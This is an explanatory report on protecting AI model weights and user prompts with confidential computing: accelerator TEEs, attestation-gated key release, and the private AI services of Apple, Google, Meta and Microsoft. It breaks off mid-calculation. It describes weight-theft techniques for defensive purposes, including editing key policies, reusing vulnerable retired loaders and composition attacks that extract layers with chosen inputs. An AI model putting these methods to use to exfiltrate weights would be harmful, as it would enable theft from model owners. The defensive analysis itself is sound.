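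When the owner of a memory region "carves" out part of it for someone else, the owner loses access to that part. The paper describes a case where a user, a model owner and a cloud provider all distrust one another. The provider's hypervisor starts with all the memory and carves out a region for the user's VM, which then carves out a smaller region for the software that runs the model. The monitor signs a report of who has access to what, and the model owner sends the encrypted weights only after checking that only that software can access the smaller region. The provider can take the memory back at any time, but the monitor wipes it first.

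This arrangement made language model inference about 2% slower than on ordinary Linux. Its main advantage is that customers could read the code that isolates them, which they can't do with most commercial firmware. They still have to trust the processor and the security chip used to verify the monitor. Tyche doesn't encrypt memory and its threat model excludes physical attacks, so it would not stop a technician from reading memory with a probe.

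### Bringing the accelerator inside the boundary

A confidential VM protects the main processor's memory, but the weights are in the accelerator's memory most of the time. If an insider can read that memory, encryption on the main processor does little to protect the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two approaches to this problem.

The first is native support, in which the accelerator has a trusted execution environment (TEE) of its own, with performance counters as well as debugging tools switched off. Weights can reach it in two ways. In the simpler design, only the accelerator can obtain the key, and the main processor passes along data that it can't read. The other design has two TEEs, and the weights take a longer path:

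1. The server copies the encrypted weights from storage into a protected environment on the main processor.
2. That environment proves which software it is running, obtains the key, and decrypts the weights in its own protected memory.
3. The main processor and the accelerator set up a secure channel, and the processor encrypts the weights again for the accelerator.
4. The encrypted weights cross to the accelerator through a buffer that the rest of the machine may see.
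5. The accelerator decrypts them in its private memory and runs the model. It encrypts the answer before sending it back.

The second approach is for accelerators without a TEE. The server attaches the accelerator to a protected environment on the main processor, and other hardware features have to keep everyone else away from it. For example, the hardware may let only certain processor cores use the accelerator, or let the server write to part of the accelerator's memory but not read from it. Alternatively, the whole VM, with the accelerator assigned to it, can be the protected environment. This is easier to build but requires trusting the VM's entire operating system and every service on it.

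| Where the weights are | Native, accelerator only | Native, two TEEs | Accelerator attached to a protected processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Main processor's memory | Encrypted | Decrypted inside the TEE, then encrypted again | Decrypted inside the TEE |
| Link to the accelerator | Encrypted | Encrypted | Readable |
| Accelerator's memory | Decrypted behind the accelerator's own protection | Decrypted behind the accelerator's own protection | Decrypted, with protection that depends on other features |

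Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the attached design "is not airtight" and may be open to side-channel attacks, because data travels to the accelerator unencrypted. A technician who tapped the link would also see the weights.

The accelerator-only design trusts the least hardware and software, since it excludes the main processor from the trusted computing base. It suits weights well, because the main processor only has to deliver them. Prompts are harder to handle, because the main processor can't read them and so can't convert their text into numbers. The user's device or the accelerator would have to do that instead. The two-TEE design avoids this problem, but a break in either environment can expose the model.

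Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the accelerator as a single device and leave the links between accelerators out of their analysis. But the largest models don't fit on one chip, so they are split across accelerators that constantly exchange intermediate results. Those results depend on both the prompt and the weights, so the links need protection too.

### Which accelerators have this protection?

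NVIDIA started researching confidential computing for GPUs around 2019 because one customer asked for it, as Jang learned at a 2025 workshop. The Hopper-generation H100 was the first GPU to offer it. NVIDIA shipped the feature in July 2023 and made it generally available in 2024, according to Jang (2025) in *American AI Exports Program Comments*. Google has since made Hopper GPUs generally available in Confidential Space, its service for organisations that want to combine data without showing it to one another.

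Hopper protects the GPU's memory by controlling access to it but doesn't encrypt the contents. Some of the control messages between the main processor and the GPU stay readable, and the timing of memory transfers could leak information. Jang adds that Hopper doesn't support confidential computing for large training runs.

The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts traffic between GPUs that work together on a large model. In June 2026 Google opened a preview of confidential VMs that pair the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell GPU, with AMD processors. Google also uses Blackwell GPUs with Intel's TDX in the platform it built for Apple's Private Cloud Compute.

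NVIDIA presented its newest hardware generation, Vera Rubin, in January 2026. The main product, the NVL72, is a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 processors. VentureBeat, which largely followed NVIDIA's account, reported that the rack encrypts every connection among them. NVIDIA calls this the first trusted execution environment to cover a whole rack. If it works as described, a model spread over dozens of GPUs would stay inside one protected boundary, which models with trillions of parameters need.

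NVIDIA says that server makers are shipping Vera Rubin systems in volume, and Google Cloud's *What’s new in AI infrastructure and orchestration in October* promotes confidential computing alongside its A5X machines, which use the NVL72. Neither statement shows that customers' models are running on these racks with full encryption switched on. Until a cloud provider or customer reports doing so, rack-wide protection is best regarded as a feature that NVIDIA has announced but others have not yet demonstrated in service.

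Google's own AI chips, TPUs, are further behind. Google DeepMind's May 2024 safety framework listed TPUs with confidential computing among the measures for its highest security level. At the October 2025 workshop, a Google representative told Jang that TPUs didn't support it yet and that more demand might lead the company to plan for it. TPUv7 does have a root of trust, a built-in component that checks the chip's software at startup, but Jang found no public documentation of memory encryption for it. Bloomberg's *Google Cloud Debuts New AI Chips, Tools for Building Agents* (2026) reported that Google unveiled two newer TPUs in April 2026. Lugani and Narjala's survey of Google's confidential computing products two months later covers NVIDIA GPUs but no TPUs.

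Amazon's Trainium chips rely on Nitro. AWS says no operator can reach data customers send to an accelerator or GPU, but Jang found no documentation of on-chip memory encryption comparable to NVIDIA's protection. In 2025 Amazon extended attestation to VMs with GPUs and AI accelerators, according to a write-up of the conference talk *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Customers can therefore check a VM's software before releasing the weights, much as in the option that treats the whole VM as the protected environment.

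AWS pairs its Trainium accelerators with its own Graviton processors and secures the servers with Nitro. Because Amazon designs the accelerator, the main processor and the isolation around them, the model owner cannot rely on an outside chip maker for protection from Amazon. AWSInsider (2024) reported that AWS aimed to encrypt every externally accessible link between chips.

AMD's Instinct GPUs are an intermediate case because they have no TEE of their own but can join an SEV-SNP virtual machine through an encrypted and authenticated link. Jang compares this to the attached design in the Pattern Labs and Anthropic paper, although that design is weaker in one respect because it leaves the link unencrypted.

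| Accelerator | TEE on the chip | Encrypted links between chips | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper | Yes | Not among the protections Jang describes | Generally available |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | Yes, with a TEE on the main processor | Yes | Google previewed RTX PRO 6000 VMs in June |
| NVIDIA Vera Rubin | Yes, across a rack | Yes, according to NVIDIA | Racks shipping, rack-wide protection not yet shown in service |
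| Google TPU | None documented | None documented | Google confirmed in October 2025 that support was missing |
| Amazon Trainium | None documented | A stated AWS goal in 2024 | Nitro isolation and VM attestation |
| AMD Instinct | No | Not among the protections Jang describes | Can join an SEV-SNP virtual machine |

Many AI developers use several kinds of chip. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs its models on NVIDIA GPUs, TPUs and Trainium. An attacker can target the least secure chip, so a model that runs on all three is only as safe as it is on that one. A developer could keep its most valuable weights on chips with a TEE, but Jang notes that this gets harder as the number of chip types grows.

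Buyers also have no common standard for comparing products, so two products labeled "confidential" can protect quite different things. The US standards agency NIST last updated its guidance on confidential computing in February 2023, five months before NVIDIA shipped the first confidential GPU, and the guidance covers only main processors. Jang found no international standard for accelerators, and a Chinese standard adopted in January 2025 doesn't cover them either.

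### The cost in speed

The best available measurement is still the added delay of less than 1% that Stanford's Hazy Research group found, on an NVIDIA H100. Some arithmetic shows why the figure is so low. At four bytes per token, an 8,000-token prompt takes up 32 kilobytes. Even at a slow 1 gigabyte per second, encrypting it takes about 32 millionths of a second. The group's model, with 32 billion parameters, meanwhile does roughly two operations per parameter for each token:

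2 × 32 billion × 8,000 ≈ 500 trillion operations

A GPU that sustains 500 trillion operations a second needs about one second for this. The arithmetic runs at normal speed because Hopper doesn't encrypt the GPU's own memory. Most of the extra work happens where data enters and leaves the GPU.

By the same reasoning, the slowdown could be larger for small models. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and the processor and GPU may exchange a small message at each step. If protection adds 0.2 milliseconds to every exchange, a large model that takes 20 milliseconds per token slows down by 1%, while a small model that takes 2 milliseconds per token slows down by 10%. Starting the service also takes longer, because all the weights have to cross the encrypted link once per start. For the 32-billion-parameter model, that is 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

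The Stanford result doesn't show how much slowdown to expect for the largest models. A 32-billion-parameter model fits on one H100, so the test included no encrypted traffic between GPUs. A trillion-parameter model would depend on that traffic for every token. Training is also more demanding, and Jang wrote in December 2025 that the H100 couldn't yet do large-scale confidential training at full performance. Lugani and Narjala promise "minimal performance impact" for Google's Blackwell VMs but give no figures. A model owner planning to serve a very large model would need to measure the slowdown on its own workload.

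### What the SL5 standard finds missing

RAND's highest security level, SL5, is for models that the most capable states would spend years trying to steal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements for reaching that level, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI developers. It requires more from accelerators than current commercial products provide and identifies three main gaps.

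The first is control over memory. Blackwell relies on a TEE on the main processor to isolate the GPU's memory and verify its code, so if an attacker breaks the processor's protection, the GPU's is at risk too. The draft instead requires the accelerator itself to decide which parts of its memory the server may read, and even the server's most privileged software must not be able to override that decision. The accelerator must cut off the server's access before decrypting incoming data and restore access only after encrypting the results. Otherwise, the server could briefly read the weights.

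Tamper protection is the second gap. NVIDIA and other vendors exclude physical attacks from their products' threat models. But weights have to be unencrypted while the chip computes with them, so the computing cores and the memory beside them are obvious targets for someone with laboratory equipment. Many secure chips protect only the small component that holds the keys. The SL5 draft extends this protection to every place where secret data is unencrypted, and suggests that a chip could erase that data when it detects tampering. It also covers manufacturing, because someone who alters a chip at the factory could add a back door that bypasses the other protections.

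The third gap is harder to see, because every step of the attack is permitted. An accelerator runs a model as a long sequence of small programs, or operations, which the server sends to it. Checking signatures ensures that each operation is an approved one, but an attacker who controls the server may still be able to choose their order and their inputs. Take a tiny layer of a model with these weights:

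| | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Input 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Multiplying an input by the weights and sending a result to the server are both normal operations. If the attacker supplies the input (1, 0), the result is (0.2, 0.7), which is the first row of weights. The input (0, 1) gives the second row. Recovering a layer with 8,192 inputs this way would take 8,192 requests. An ordinary user can't do this, because a prompt passes through all the layers and the user sees only the final answer. An attacker on the server can stop after one layer and export the intermediate result. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and write that current products have no mechanism to prevent it.

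Thiergart and colleagues consider two defences promising. One comes from Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for AI accelerators. By their account, the accelerator controls its own memory isolation, which removes the main processor from the trusted computing base. Its firmware also checks the sequence of tasks, so it could reject an export after only one layer. Ascend-CC is close to the accelerator-only design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, but adds the check on task order.

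The other defence is to combine many operations into one larger program, called a fused kernel, and to verify that it never releases secret data, alone or together with the other approved programs. The server then can't stop the calculation between the combined steps. A model developer could do this without waiting for a chip maker, but it would make the developer's software more complicated.

Both defences work best when the workload is predictable. Serving a finished model repeats much the same steps for each token, so restricting it to an approved sequence is realistic. Researchers who study a model's internals often need to stop it halfway and read the intermediate values, and an attacker's request to do this would look almost identical. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether these checks are feasible for training, fine-tuning and this kind of research.

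The hardware gaps will take longer to close than the software ones, because new security features need years of chip design and can't be added to finished hardware. The task force wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so in its draft it tells them to negotiate with accelerator vendors while the chips are still at the architecture stage.

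## How are encrypted weights opened only for approved code?

A protected environment starts out empty, so the model owner has to load the weights into it without exposing the decryption key. For example, a model with one trillion parameters at one byte each has about 1 terabyte of weights, which are stored encrypted in a cloud storage bucket. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker controls the bucket and every machine outside the protected environment, so the weights stay secret only if the attacker can't get the key.

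### A 32-byte key for a terabyte of weights

The owner encrypts the weights with a random 256-bit data key, then uses a key management service (KMS) to encrypt, or "wrap", that data key with a second key that never leaves the service. This is called envelope encryption. The wrapped data key can be stored in the bucket with the weights because it is useless until the KMS unwraps it. To open the model, a server needs the KMS to decrypt only the 32-byte data key, not the whole terabyte of weights.

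AES-GCM, a widely used encryption method, can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes in one operation, so the owner has to split a terabyte of weights into at least 15 pieces and use a different starting value for each. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that weights are large enough to run into a cipher's limits, especially if the owner encrypts many models with the same key.

### From measurement to decrypted weights

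The program that needs the data key is a loader, which decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerators. The exchange between the loader and the KMS goes roughly like this:

1. The owner packs the loader and its operating system into an image. A build tool computes the image's hash, called the reference measurement. Suppose it begins with 9f3a.
2. The owner writes this hash into the key's policy, which now allows the KMS to unwrap the data key only for software with that measurement.
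3. A server starts the image, and the platform underneath records the hash of what actually started.
4. The loader generates a new pair of keys in protected memory. Anyone may see the public key, but the private key never leaves that memory.
5. The platform signs an attestation document that contains the measurement and the public key.
6. The loader sends the document and the wrapped data key to the KMS through programs on the host that nobody has to trust.
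7. The KMS checks the signature and compares the measurement with the policy. If they match, it unwraps the data key and encrypts it again with the loader's public key.
8. The loader recovers the data key with its private key, fetches the terabyte from the bucket, and decrypts it piece by piece.

The KMS encrypts its reply with the fresh public key in the attestation document, so only the loader's private key can decrypt it. An insider on the host can copy the document and send it to the KMS again, but can't read the reply. Substituting another public key would invalidate the document's signature. AWS builds this protection into its own KMS, which never returns an unencrypted key in response to an attested request.

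Other parties who check attestation documents also need to know that the documents are recent. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves*, by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, recommends checking both the timestamp and a nonce, a random number that the checker chose for that exchange.

The same pattern works outside Amazon. In an NVIDIA reference design, a "key broker" releases a model's decryption keys to confidential GPUs only after they prove what they are running.

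### Nitro Enclaves

In 2020, Amazon introduced Nitro Enclaves, small sealed virtual machines (VMs) carved out of a customer's larger VM. An enclave has its own operating system but no permanent storage, no network connection and no way to log in. It can communicate only with the larger VM, called its parent, through a local channel, so the parent has to forward the enclave's encrypted messages to the KMS.

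The parent is outside the trusted computing base (TCB). Trail of Bits advises customers to assume that an attacker fully controls the parent's operating system. Such an attacker can shut the enclave down but shouldn't be able to read its memory.

The TCB still includes Amazon's hardware, the hypervisor (which also supplies the enclave's clock), and everything inside the enclave. Trail of Bits treats the enclave as a single zone, so a break-in to any component counts as a break-in to all of them. It also notes that an enclave may share the processor's L3 cache with its parent, which could open a side channel. A customer can avoid sharing the cache by giving the enclave a whole NUMA node (a group of cores and the memory closest to them), but this wastes expensive hardware.

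An enclave is a poor fit for a trillion-parameter model and is better suited to a small model or a service that protects keys. According to the Linux kernel documentation, all of an enclave's cores and memory must come from one NUMA node, and the documentation describes no way to give it an accelerator.

### Attesting a whole VM with NitroTPM

NitroTPM, Amazon's virtual security chip, can attest to an entire VM, including one with accelerators attached. Customers could already build VMs that shut out their own administrators, but AWS (2025) acknowledged that they could not verify that a particular VM was configured this way. EC2 instance attestation, which AWS launched in September 2025, lets them check.

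The customer builds a machine image and its reference measurements. As the VM starts, NitroTPM records hashes in numbered registers called PCRs. A sample policy from AWS requires particular values in PCR4, which covers the software that boots the machine, and PCR12, which covers additions such as extra start-up options. In the sample, PCR12 must be all zeros, which means nobody added any.

The measurements describe only how the VM started. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* explains that later changes to the software show up in the measurements only after a restart, and only if they survive it. The customer therefore has to prevent changes to the running machine. AWS suggests using a read-only file system and dm-verity, a tool that checks the disk's contents against a stored hash.

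AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* also leaves the customer responsible for what goes into the image. If the owner of the trillion-parameter model forgets to remove the remote login program, the VM will still pass attestation, the KMS will release the key, and an administrator can log in and copy the weights.

| | Nitro Enclave | VM attested through NitroTPM |
|---|---|---|
| What the measurement covers | The enclave's image | The whole VM's image, as it started |
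| Amazon's part of the TCB | Nitro hardware and hypervisor | Nitro hardware and hypervisor, including NitroTPM |
| Customer's part of the TCB | The enclave's small operating system and program | The VM's full operating system, drivers and services |
| Who is shut out | The parent VM and its administrators | The customer's administrators, if the image gives them no way in |
| Terabyte model on accelerators | Poor fit | Possible |

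Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) sketches a design that keeps the customer's part small while using accelerators. Most of the software that serves the model stays outside the trusted area, where engineers can change it often. A small loader runs in a separate VM and looks like an accelerator to the rest of the system. It accepts only programs signed by a secured build server, which is supposed to ensure that several engineers have reviewed them. The loader's measurement doesn't cover these programs, so the build server and its signing key are also part of the TCB. Anthropic described this as early research and said it would rely on its cloud providers for the hypervisor and the physical security of the data centre.

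Distrust, a security firm, objects to relying on any single company's signature. Its EnclaveOS is meant to collect attestations from several kinds of hardware and to treat the machine as compromised unless they agree. This would make attestations harder to forge, but it wouldn't keep weights secret if the processor holding them leaked its memory. EnclaveOS is still a proof of concept and supports only Nitro.

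### Three places for the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations for the KMS that guards the model.

| Location | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own KMS | Ready-made support for attestation | The provider, or anyone who takes over the owner's cloud account, may be able to get the key |
| A server that the model owner runs | The provider doesn't control the key | The owner has to build a secure KMS and check attestations correctly |
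| Inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) | The key never leaves protected memory | Keeping the key through restarts and updates is hard |

The provider's KMS is the easiest to use, but it requires some of the trust in the provider that the TEE was supposed to remove, because the provider writes the software that enforces the policy.

A model owner that runs its own KMS must protect the keys and keep the service reachable over an outside network. AWS also leaves such customers to write the software that reads and validates Nitro's documents. If that software checked the measurement but not the signature, anyone could write 9f3a into a fake document and receive the data key. A company can have a specialist do the verification, as Cohere does by using Intel's service for its encrypted product. Anthropic is exploring an arrangement in which other parties check the trusted code and run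 independent key servers.

Running the key management service (KMS) inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) avoids the connection to an outside service. But an enclave has no permanent storage, so its keys are lost when it stops. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest an enclave that is always on and holds the keys in encrypted memory. If every copy of that enclave failed at once, the encrypted weights would be permanently unreadable unless the owner had a backup of the key. Someone could steal that backup.

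AWS's *NitroTPM for Amazon EC2 instances* describes a partial remedy called sealing. The VM stores a key in encrypted form and can recover it after a restart, but only if a chosen PCR has the right value. Replacing the software changes that value, so the owner has to move the key to the new version before retiring the old one.

### Why editing the policy is as good as having the weights

Suppose an administrator can't read the data key but can edit the policy that protects it. The administrator writes a short program that prints any key it receives, then replaces the approved hash, 9f3a, with that program's hash. The program now passes the KMS's check, so the KMS releases the key. With a copy of the encrypted file, the administrator can then decrypt the whole model on any computer. This attack doesn't require breaking the TEE or forging an attestation. Deleting the attestation condition from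 the policy would also work.

The same goes for whoever chooses the reference measurement. An engineer who can get a malicious loader approved doesn't need permission to edit the policy, because a colleague will add the loader's hash to it in an ordinary release.

If a customer creates an AWS key without writing a policy, AWS supplies one that gives the owning account full access, including decryption. Adding a rule that lets attested software decrypt doesn't remove that access. AWS suggests removing decryption from the account's general permissions. That stops administrators from decrypting directly, but one who can still edit the policy could restore the permission.

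Owners can limit the damage by restricting who may edit the policy and logging each time the KMS decrypts the weights. For very risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the KMS offline until a server needs to load the weights. A server that runs for a month might need the KMS for only a few minutes.

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which introduced the security levels SL1 to SL5, goes further. From SL4 upwards, it calls for the key that encrypts the weights to be generated inside the TEE and stored nowhere else. The TEE must run only audited, signed code and resist physical attack. RAND qualifies this with "when available" because confidential computing on GPUs was new and didn't yet protect against physical attacks.

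Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that SL4 and SL5 effectively require a KMS inside the TEE. They are not fully independent of RAND, since the chief executive of Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, co-wrote RAND's report. But their reasoning is sound, because an administrator can't redirect the key if no service outside the TEE can release it.

The owner will eventually need to update the loader, and the old version needs a rule for when to pass the key to the new one. If the old version accepts any program with the owner's signature, whoever controls the signing key can get the weights. If it accepts no other program, the owner can't fix bugs without starting again from another copy of the model. A practical solution is to make approval slow and visible. For SL4, RAND recommends waiting at least 24 hours between the proposal and approval of any change to the code that handles the weights,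 so that an attacker can't get a change approved overnight.

### Approved code can still leak

A matching measurement shows that the server started the expected program, but not that the program is safe. RAND gives the example of code that returns a single weight when someone supplies its position in the model. At a million requests a second, this code would reveal every weight of a trillion-parameter model in under 12 days, even though it looks harmless and never copies the whole file. Code that runs the model with an arbitrary loss function (the formula that scores its errors) and returns the score can also reveal the weights, and a reviewer is less likely to notice.

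Accidental bugs in the loader are dangerous too. An attacker who controls the host can try to trigger one by sending the loader malformed data, or tamper with its network traffic. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend removing every library the loader doesn't need.

They also want everyone who relies on the loader to be able to read its source code. The model owner and the cloud provider can share the code between themselves, or they can publish it so that users can check what happens to their prompts. Publishing it needn't reveal any secrets, because the loader contains neither the weights nor the key when it starts. A well-designed loader can serve many models, so auditors don't have to start over with each one.

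Reading the source isn't enough if someone else compiled it, because the company that builds the image could add a few lines that aren't in the published code. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same source gets a byte-for-byte identical file. If the model owner builds the loader and gets the hash 9f3a, and the provider builds it separately and gets the same hash, neither has added code.

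Reproducing a build exactly is hard because ordinary build tools often insert the build time or put files in a different order. Every stage has to be reproducible, including packaging the finished image. If that isn't possible, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source, but they have to judge whether the differences matter.

If two builders both use a compiler that an attacker has altered, they will get identical malicious files. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 talk showing that build tools for Intel's SGX enclaves arrived over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker could have replaced them. Distrust tries to avoid this by building its whole system from source code, including the tools that compile it.

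### Public logs

A company could still approve a special version of its loader for just one day. Public logs are meant to make that visible. A transparency log is a list of software versions that anyone can read and that the operator can only add to. The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then repeats this with the results until one hash remains. In a log with 1,024 entries, ten hashes are enough to prove that 9f3a is in the log. If the operator changes or deletes an old entry, the final hash is no longer consistent with the one that outsiders saved earlier. Outsiders also need to compare their saved hashes with each other, in case the operator shows different lists to different people.

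The KMS could refuse to release the data key to any version that isn't in the log. An insider would then have to publish a malicious loader's hash before using it. The log wouldn't stop the theft and would help only if someone was watching for unexplained entries. Outsiders also learn little from an entry unless they can reproduce the hash from published source code. For a model owner that writes its own key policy, the main benefit is a record that its own insiders can't quietly erase.

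### Retired versions

Suppose the loader with hash 9f3a has a bug that lets the host run its own code inside the TEE. The owner releases a corrected version, b71c, and adds it to the policy so that servers can switch gradually. If nobody removes 9f3a from the policy afterwards, an attacker can start the old loader, which will pass attestation because it is genuine. The KMS then releases the data key, and the attacker uses the bug to steal it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave".

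Removing one program's hash from a policy is simple, but some policies approve a signer instead of a particular program. For VMs that use Secure Boot, which runs only software with an accepted signature, AWS recommends basing the policy on PCR7. According to Distrust, PCR7 records the Secure Boot settings and certificates, so an old loader with a valid signature could still pass. To block it, the owner would have to revoke that version or change the certificate.

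Changing the policy also comes too late if someone has already taken the data key. The owner can encrypt the weights again with a new key, but the old key still decrypts any copy of the old file. A thief can keep a terabyte of ciphertext for years and wait for a leaked key or a better method of attack, which is one reason to guard the bucket even though its contents are encrypted.

### Weights before deployment

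These protections cover the trillion-parameter model only once someone has encrypted it. Training usually takes place outside a TEE, so the finished weights already exist unencrypted on the developer's own systems. Training programs also save copies along the way so that a crash doesn't waste weeks of work. A thief who finds one unprotected copy can read the weights without attacking the loader or the KMS.

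RAND's requirements reflect how easily copies of the weights multiply. At SL2, RAND accounts for the possibility that researchers may have copied the weights to other servers without anyone keeping track. From SL3 up, it requires all copies to be kept in a small number of centrally managed places. RAND also notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their internals needs full access to the weights.

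Pattern Labs and Anthropic outline two ways to close this gap. The simpler one is to harden the training servers as well as possible, encrypt the finished model, and destroy every unencrypted copy. This needs no new hardware, but the weights are exposed throughout training, and the owner has to find all the unencrypted copies.

The other is confidential training, in which the model is inside a TEE from the start and even its developer can't read the weights directly. The last step, encrypting the finished weights, could already work with Amazon's KMS. When attested software requests a new data key, AWS returns one copy of the key that only that software can open and another encrypted for storage. The training environment could then encrypt the terabyte of weights without anyone seeing the key.

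Training itself is the difficult part, because a large run uses thousands of accelerators, which would all have to be inside the protected boundary, along with the links between them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic don't offer a design for this, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), a plan for SL5 facilities, is about protecting models that have already been trained.

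## What do private AI services promise about users' prompts?

Four large companies each say that their own staff can't read what users send to their AI services. Before sending a prompt to one of these services, a phone can require the server to prove what software it is running. A key service can make a similar check before releasing a model's weights.

- Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests that are too demanding for a phone or computer. 9to5Mac (2026) reported that Siri would try the device first, then Apple's own servers, and use Google's cloud only when necessary.
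- Google's Private AI Compute, launched in November 2025, runs Gemini models on personal data such as what is on a phone's screen. Google (2025) describes the design in a technical brief.
- Meta's Private Processing runs AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of unread messages. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025), which the company updated in October 2026, is the most detailed of the four descriptions. According to PPC Land, the service now also runs Incognito Chat, a private way to talk to Meta's assistant.
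- Microsoft's confidential inferencing is for businesses that build their own applications. Microsoft's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing* set out the plan in September 2024, but the service still seems to cover only Whisper, a model that transcribes speech. Russinovich (2026), in *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign*, a June talk by the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud, appears to list it as a preview.

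### Where does the encryption end?

In an ordinary AI service, the user's encryption ends at a load balancer. Even if the server behind it has a trusted execution environment (TEE), the prompt is first readable on the load balancer, which the provider's network staff administer. The user can't tell whether encryption ends there or inside the TEE, because the connection looks equally secure in both cases.

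The obvious solution is to run the encrypted connection all the way to the TEE. Microsoft considered this impractical for a large service, because efficient load balancing depends on ending the connection at the load balancer. It adds a second layer of encryption instead:

1. The user's software gets a public key from Microsoft's key management service (KMS). It also gets evidence that secure hardware generated the key and that a published policy controls which machines can have the matching private key.
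2. The software checks the evidence, encrypts the prompt with the public key, and sends it over an ordinary secure connection.
3. The load balancer removes the outer encryption, finds only ciphertext inside, and forwards it to a free machine.
4. A program inside that machine's TEE decrypts the prompt. If it doesn't have the private key yet, it must first prove to the KMS what software it is running.
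5. The same program encrypts the answer so that only the user's software can read it.

Meta runs the connection to the trusted execution environment (TEE) by wrapping it in another protocol that its load balancers can handle, so each session has its own keys. In Microsoft's service, by contrast, many prompts are encrypted with the same public key until the key management service (KMS) replaces it. Someone who had recorded the traffic and later stole the private key could read all of those prompts.

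Google's users connect to a front-end server inside an AMD TEE, which passes the prompt over encrypted links to the servers that run the model. According to Apple's 2024 description of PCC, the user's device encrypts each request for particular servers whose software it has verified, so the load balancers can't read the request. All four companies are more specific than Amazon, which hasn't said which machine in Mantle decrypts a prompt.

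A prompt may still be exposed after it reaches the protected area. Meta uses NVIDIA's H100, which doesn't encrypt traffic between GPUs, so when a model runs on several GPUs, data derived from users' messages travels between them unencrypted. Meta argues that the links are very fast and that nobody sells equipment to tap them. That offers some protection against a technician, but less against a state that could build the equipment.

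Google runs its models on TPUs and has not documented a TEE for them like the one in NVIDIA's GPUs. Google says its "hardened TPU platform" provides comparable protection and that nobody can open a command line on it. This is closer to Amazon's approach of removing staff access than to using a TEE to protect data from whoever runs the machine.

### What does the user's device check?

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare a private AI service to end-to-end encrypted messaging in which the model is the other party. They consider letting users check what software handles their data optional but useful. Users who can't check have to trust the model owner as well as the cloud provider.

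WhatsApp does the check on the phone. The app contains AMD's root key and a key from Cloudflare, the internet company that keeps the log of Meta's software. For each new connection, the app sends the server a random number, and the server returns an attestation signed by its AMD chip. The app sends the user's data only after verifying that the attestation includes the random number and the connection's public key, that the chip's firmware is recent enough, and that Cloudflare has signed the hash of each piece of software.

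The app also rejects software that Meta has withdrawn. Meta publishes a new list of withdrawn versions every three hours, and the signature on each list expires after 24 hours. An insider who wanted to run an old version with a known bug could therefore show phones an outdated list for at most a day.

Meta's log is weaker than transparency logs that use hashes to let outsiders prove that nobody has removed an entry. Meta acknowledges that its log is a simple list kept by a third party, Cloudflare, so users have to trust Cloudflare not to alter or hide entries.

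Google's check depends more on Google, because one of the company's internal services attests each server and gives it a secret key if it passes. The phone connects only to servers that can prove they have such a key. Google publishes the hashes of its application software before using it, but in November 2025 outsiders couldn't yet inspect the attestations to confirm that the servers ran that software. Google planned to allow this, partly to address the threat of "undiscoverable modification of the system". Without outside inspection, the design protects users from a rogue employee much better than from Google itself.

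Apple lets outsiders inspect the most. It publishes every program that PCC runs and gives security researchers access to live servers in a special research mode. Meta releases its programs to eligible researchers but keeps its models and system prompts (the standing instructions to the model) private. Microsoft wants to publish source code where it can, but some OpenAI models run on proprietary code. For that code, it relies on restricting access to networks and disks.

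Microsoft can also update its software without asking users, as long as it first records the new version in a public ledger. It argues that urgent security fixes can't wait for every customer's approval. Under this policy, an auditor may discover a malicious update only after it has handled prompts, but Microsoft can't give one customer a special version without leaving a record.

When Apple moved part of PCC to Google's cloud, it no longer owned the machines running that part. It kept control of the software, and Apple devices accept only versions that Apple has approved. Apple also keeps a ledger of every Google server in the fleet. For components that could leak user data, Apple requires attestation to rest on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so one dishonest or compromised vendor can't fake a server alone. Apple said in June 2026 that it would phase in these protections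 over a summer preview, so early users may not have had all of them.

### What do the services log?

Engineers still need some information to repair a service they can't log in to. Meta's developers write a list of permitted log messages, and the TEE blocks everything else. The list is part of the attested software, so an insider can't add to it undetected. Logs leave a server unfiltered while it is starting up, before it has the keys to receive user data, and the server can't return to that state later. Crash reports omit any part of memory that the software can't match to known code, because that part might contain a user's text.

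Microsoft says its billing system needs the length of each answer. Its servers also keep some of the model's intermediate results for speed, and the company is researching whether this creates security risks. Meta deletes such results when each request ends, which slows its service somewhat. Google blocks all output by default and says it collects usage statistics only in a form that hides individuals. Apple said in 2024 that only predefined logs and measurements can leave a server.

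Some prompts produce text that has to leave the TEE. For example, when a WhatsApp user asks for a sports score, the model writes a search query, and the TEE sends it unencrypted to Meta, which forwards it to a search company. Each prompt can produce up to five queries of up to 100 characters each, which is enough to reveal an illness or a legal problem. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity to the query, shows the user exactly what it sent, and lets the user turn searching off.

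### Can an insider choose which server gets a prompt?

Suppose that a service has 10,000 servers and an insider has secretly broken into one of them. If the insider can send a particular journalist's requests to that server, the first request is enough. If the service spreads requests at random, the chance of catching at least one of the journalist's next 1,000 requests is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 9.5%

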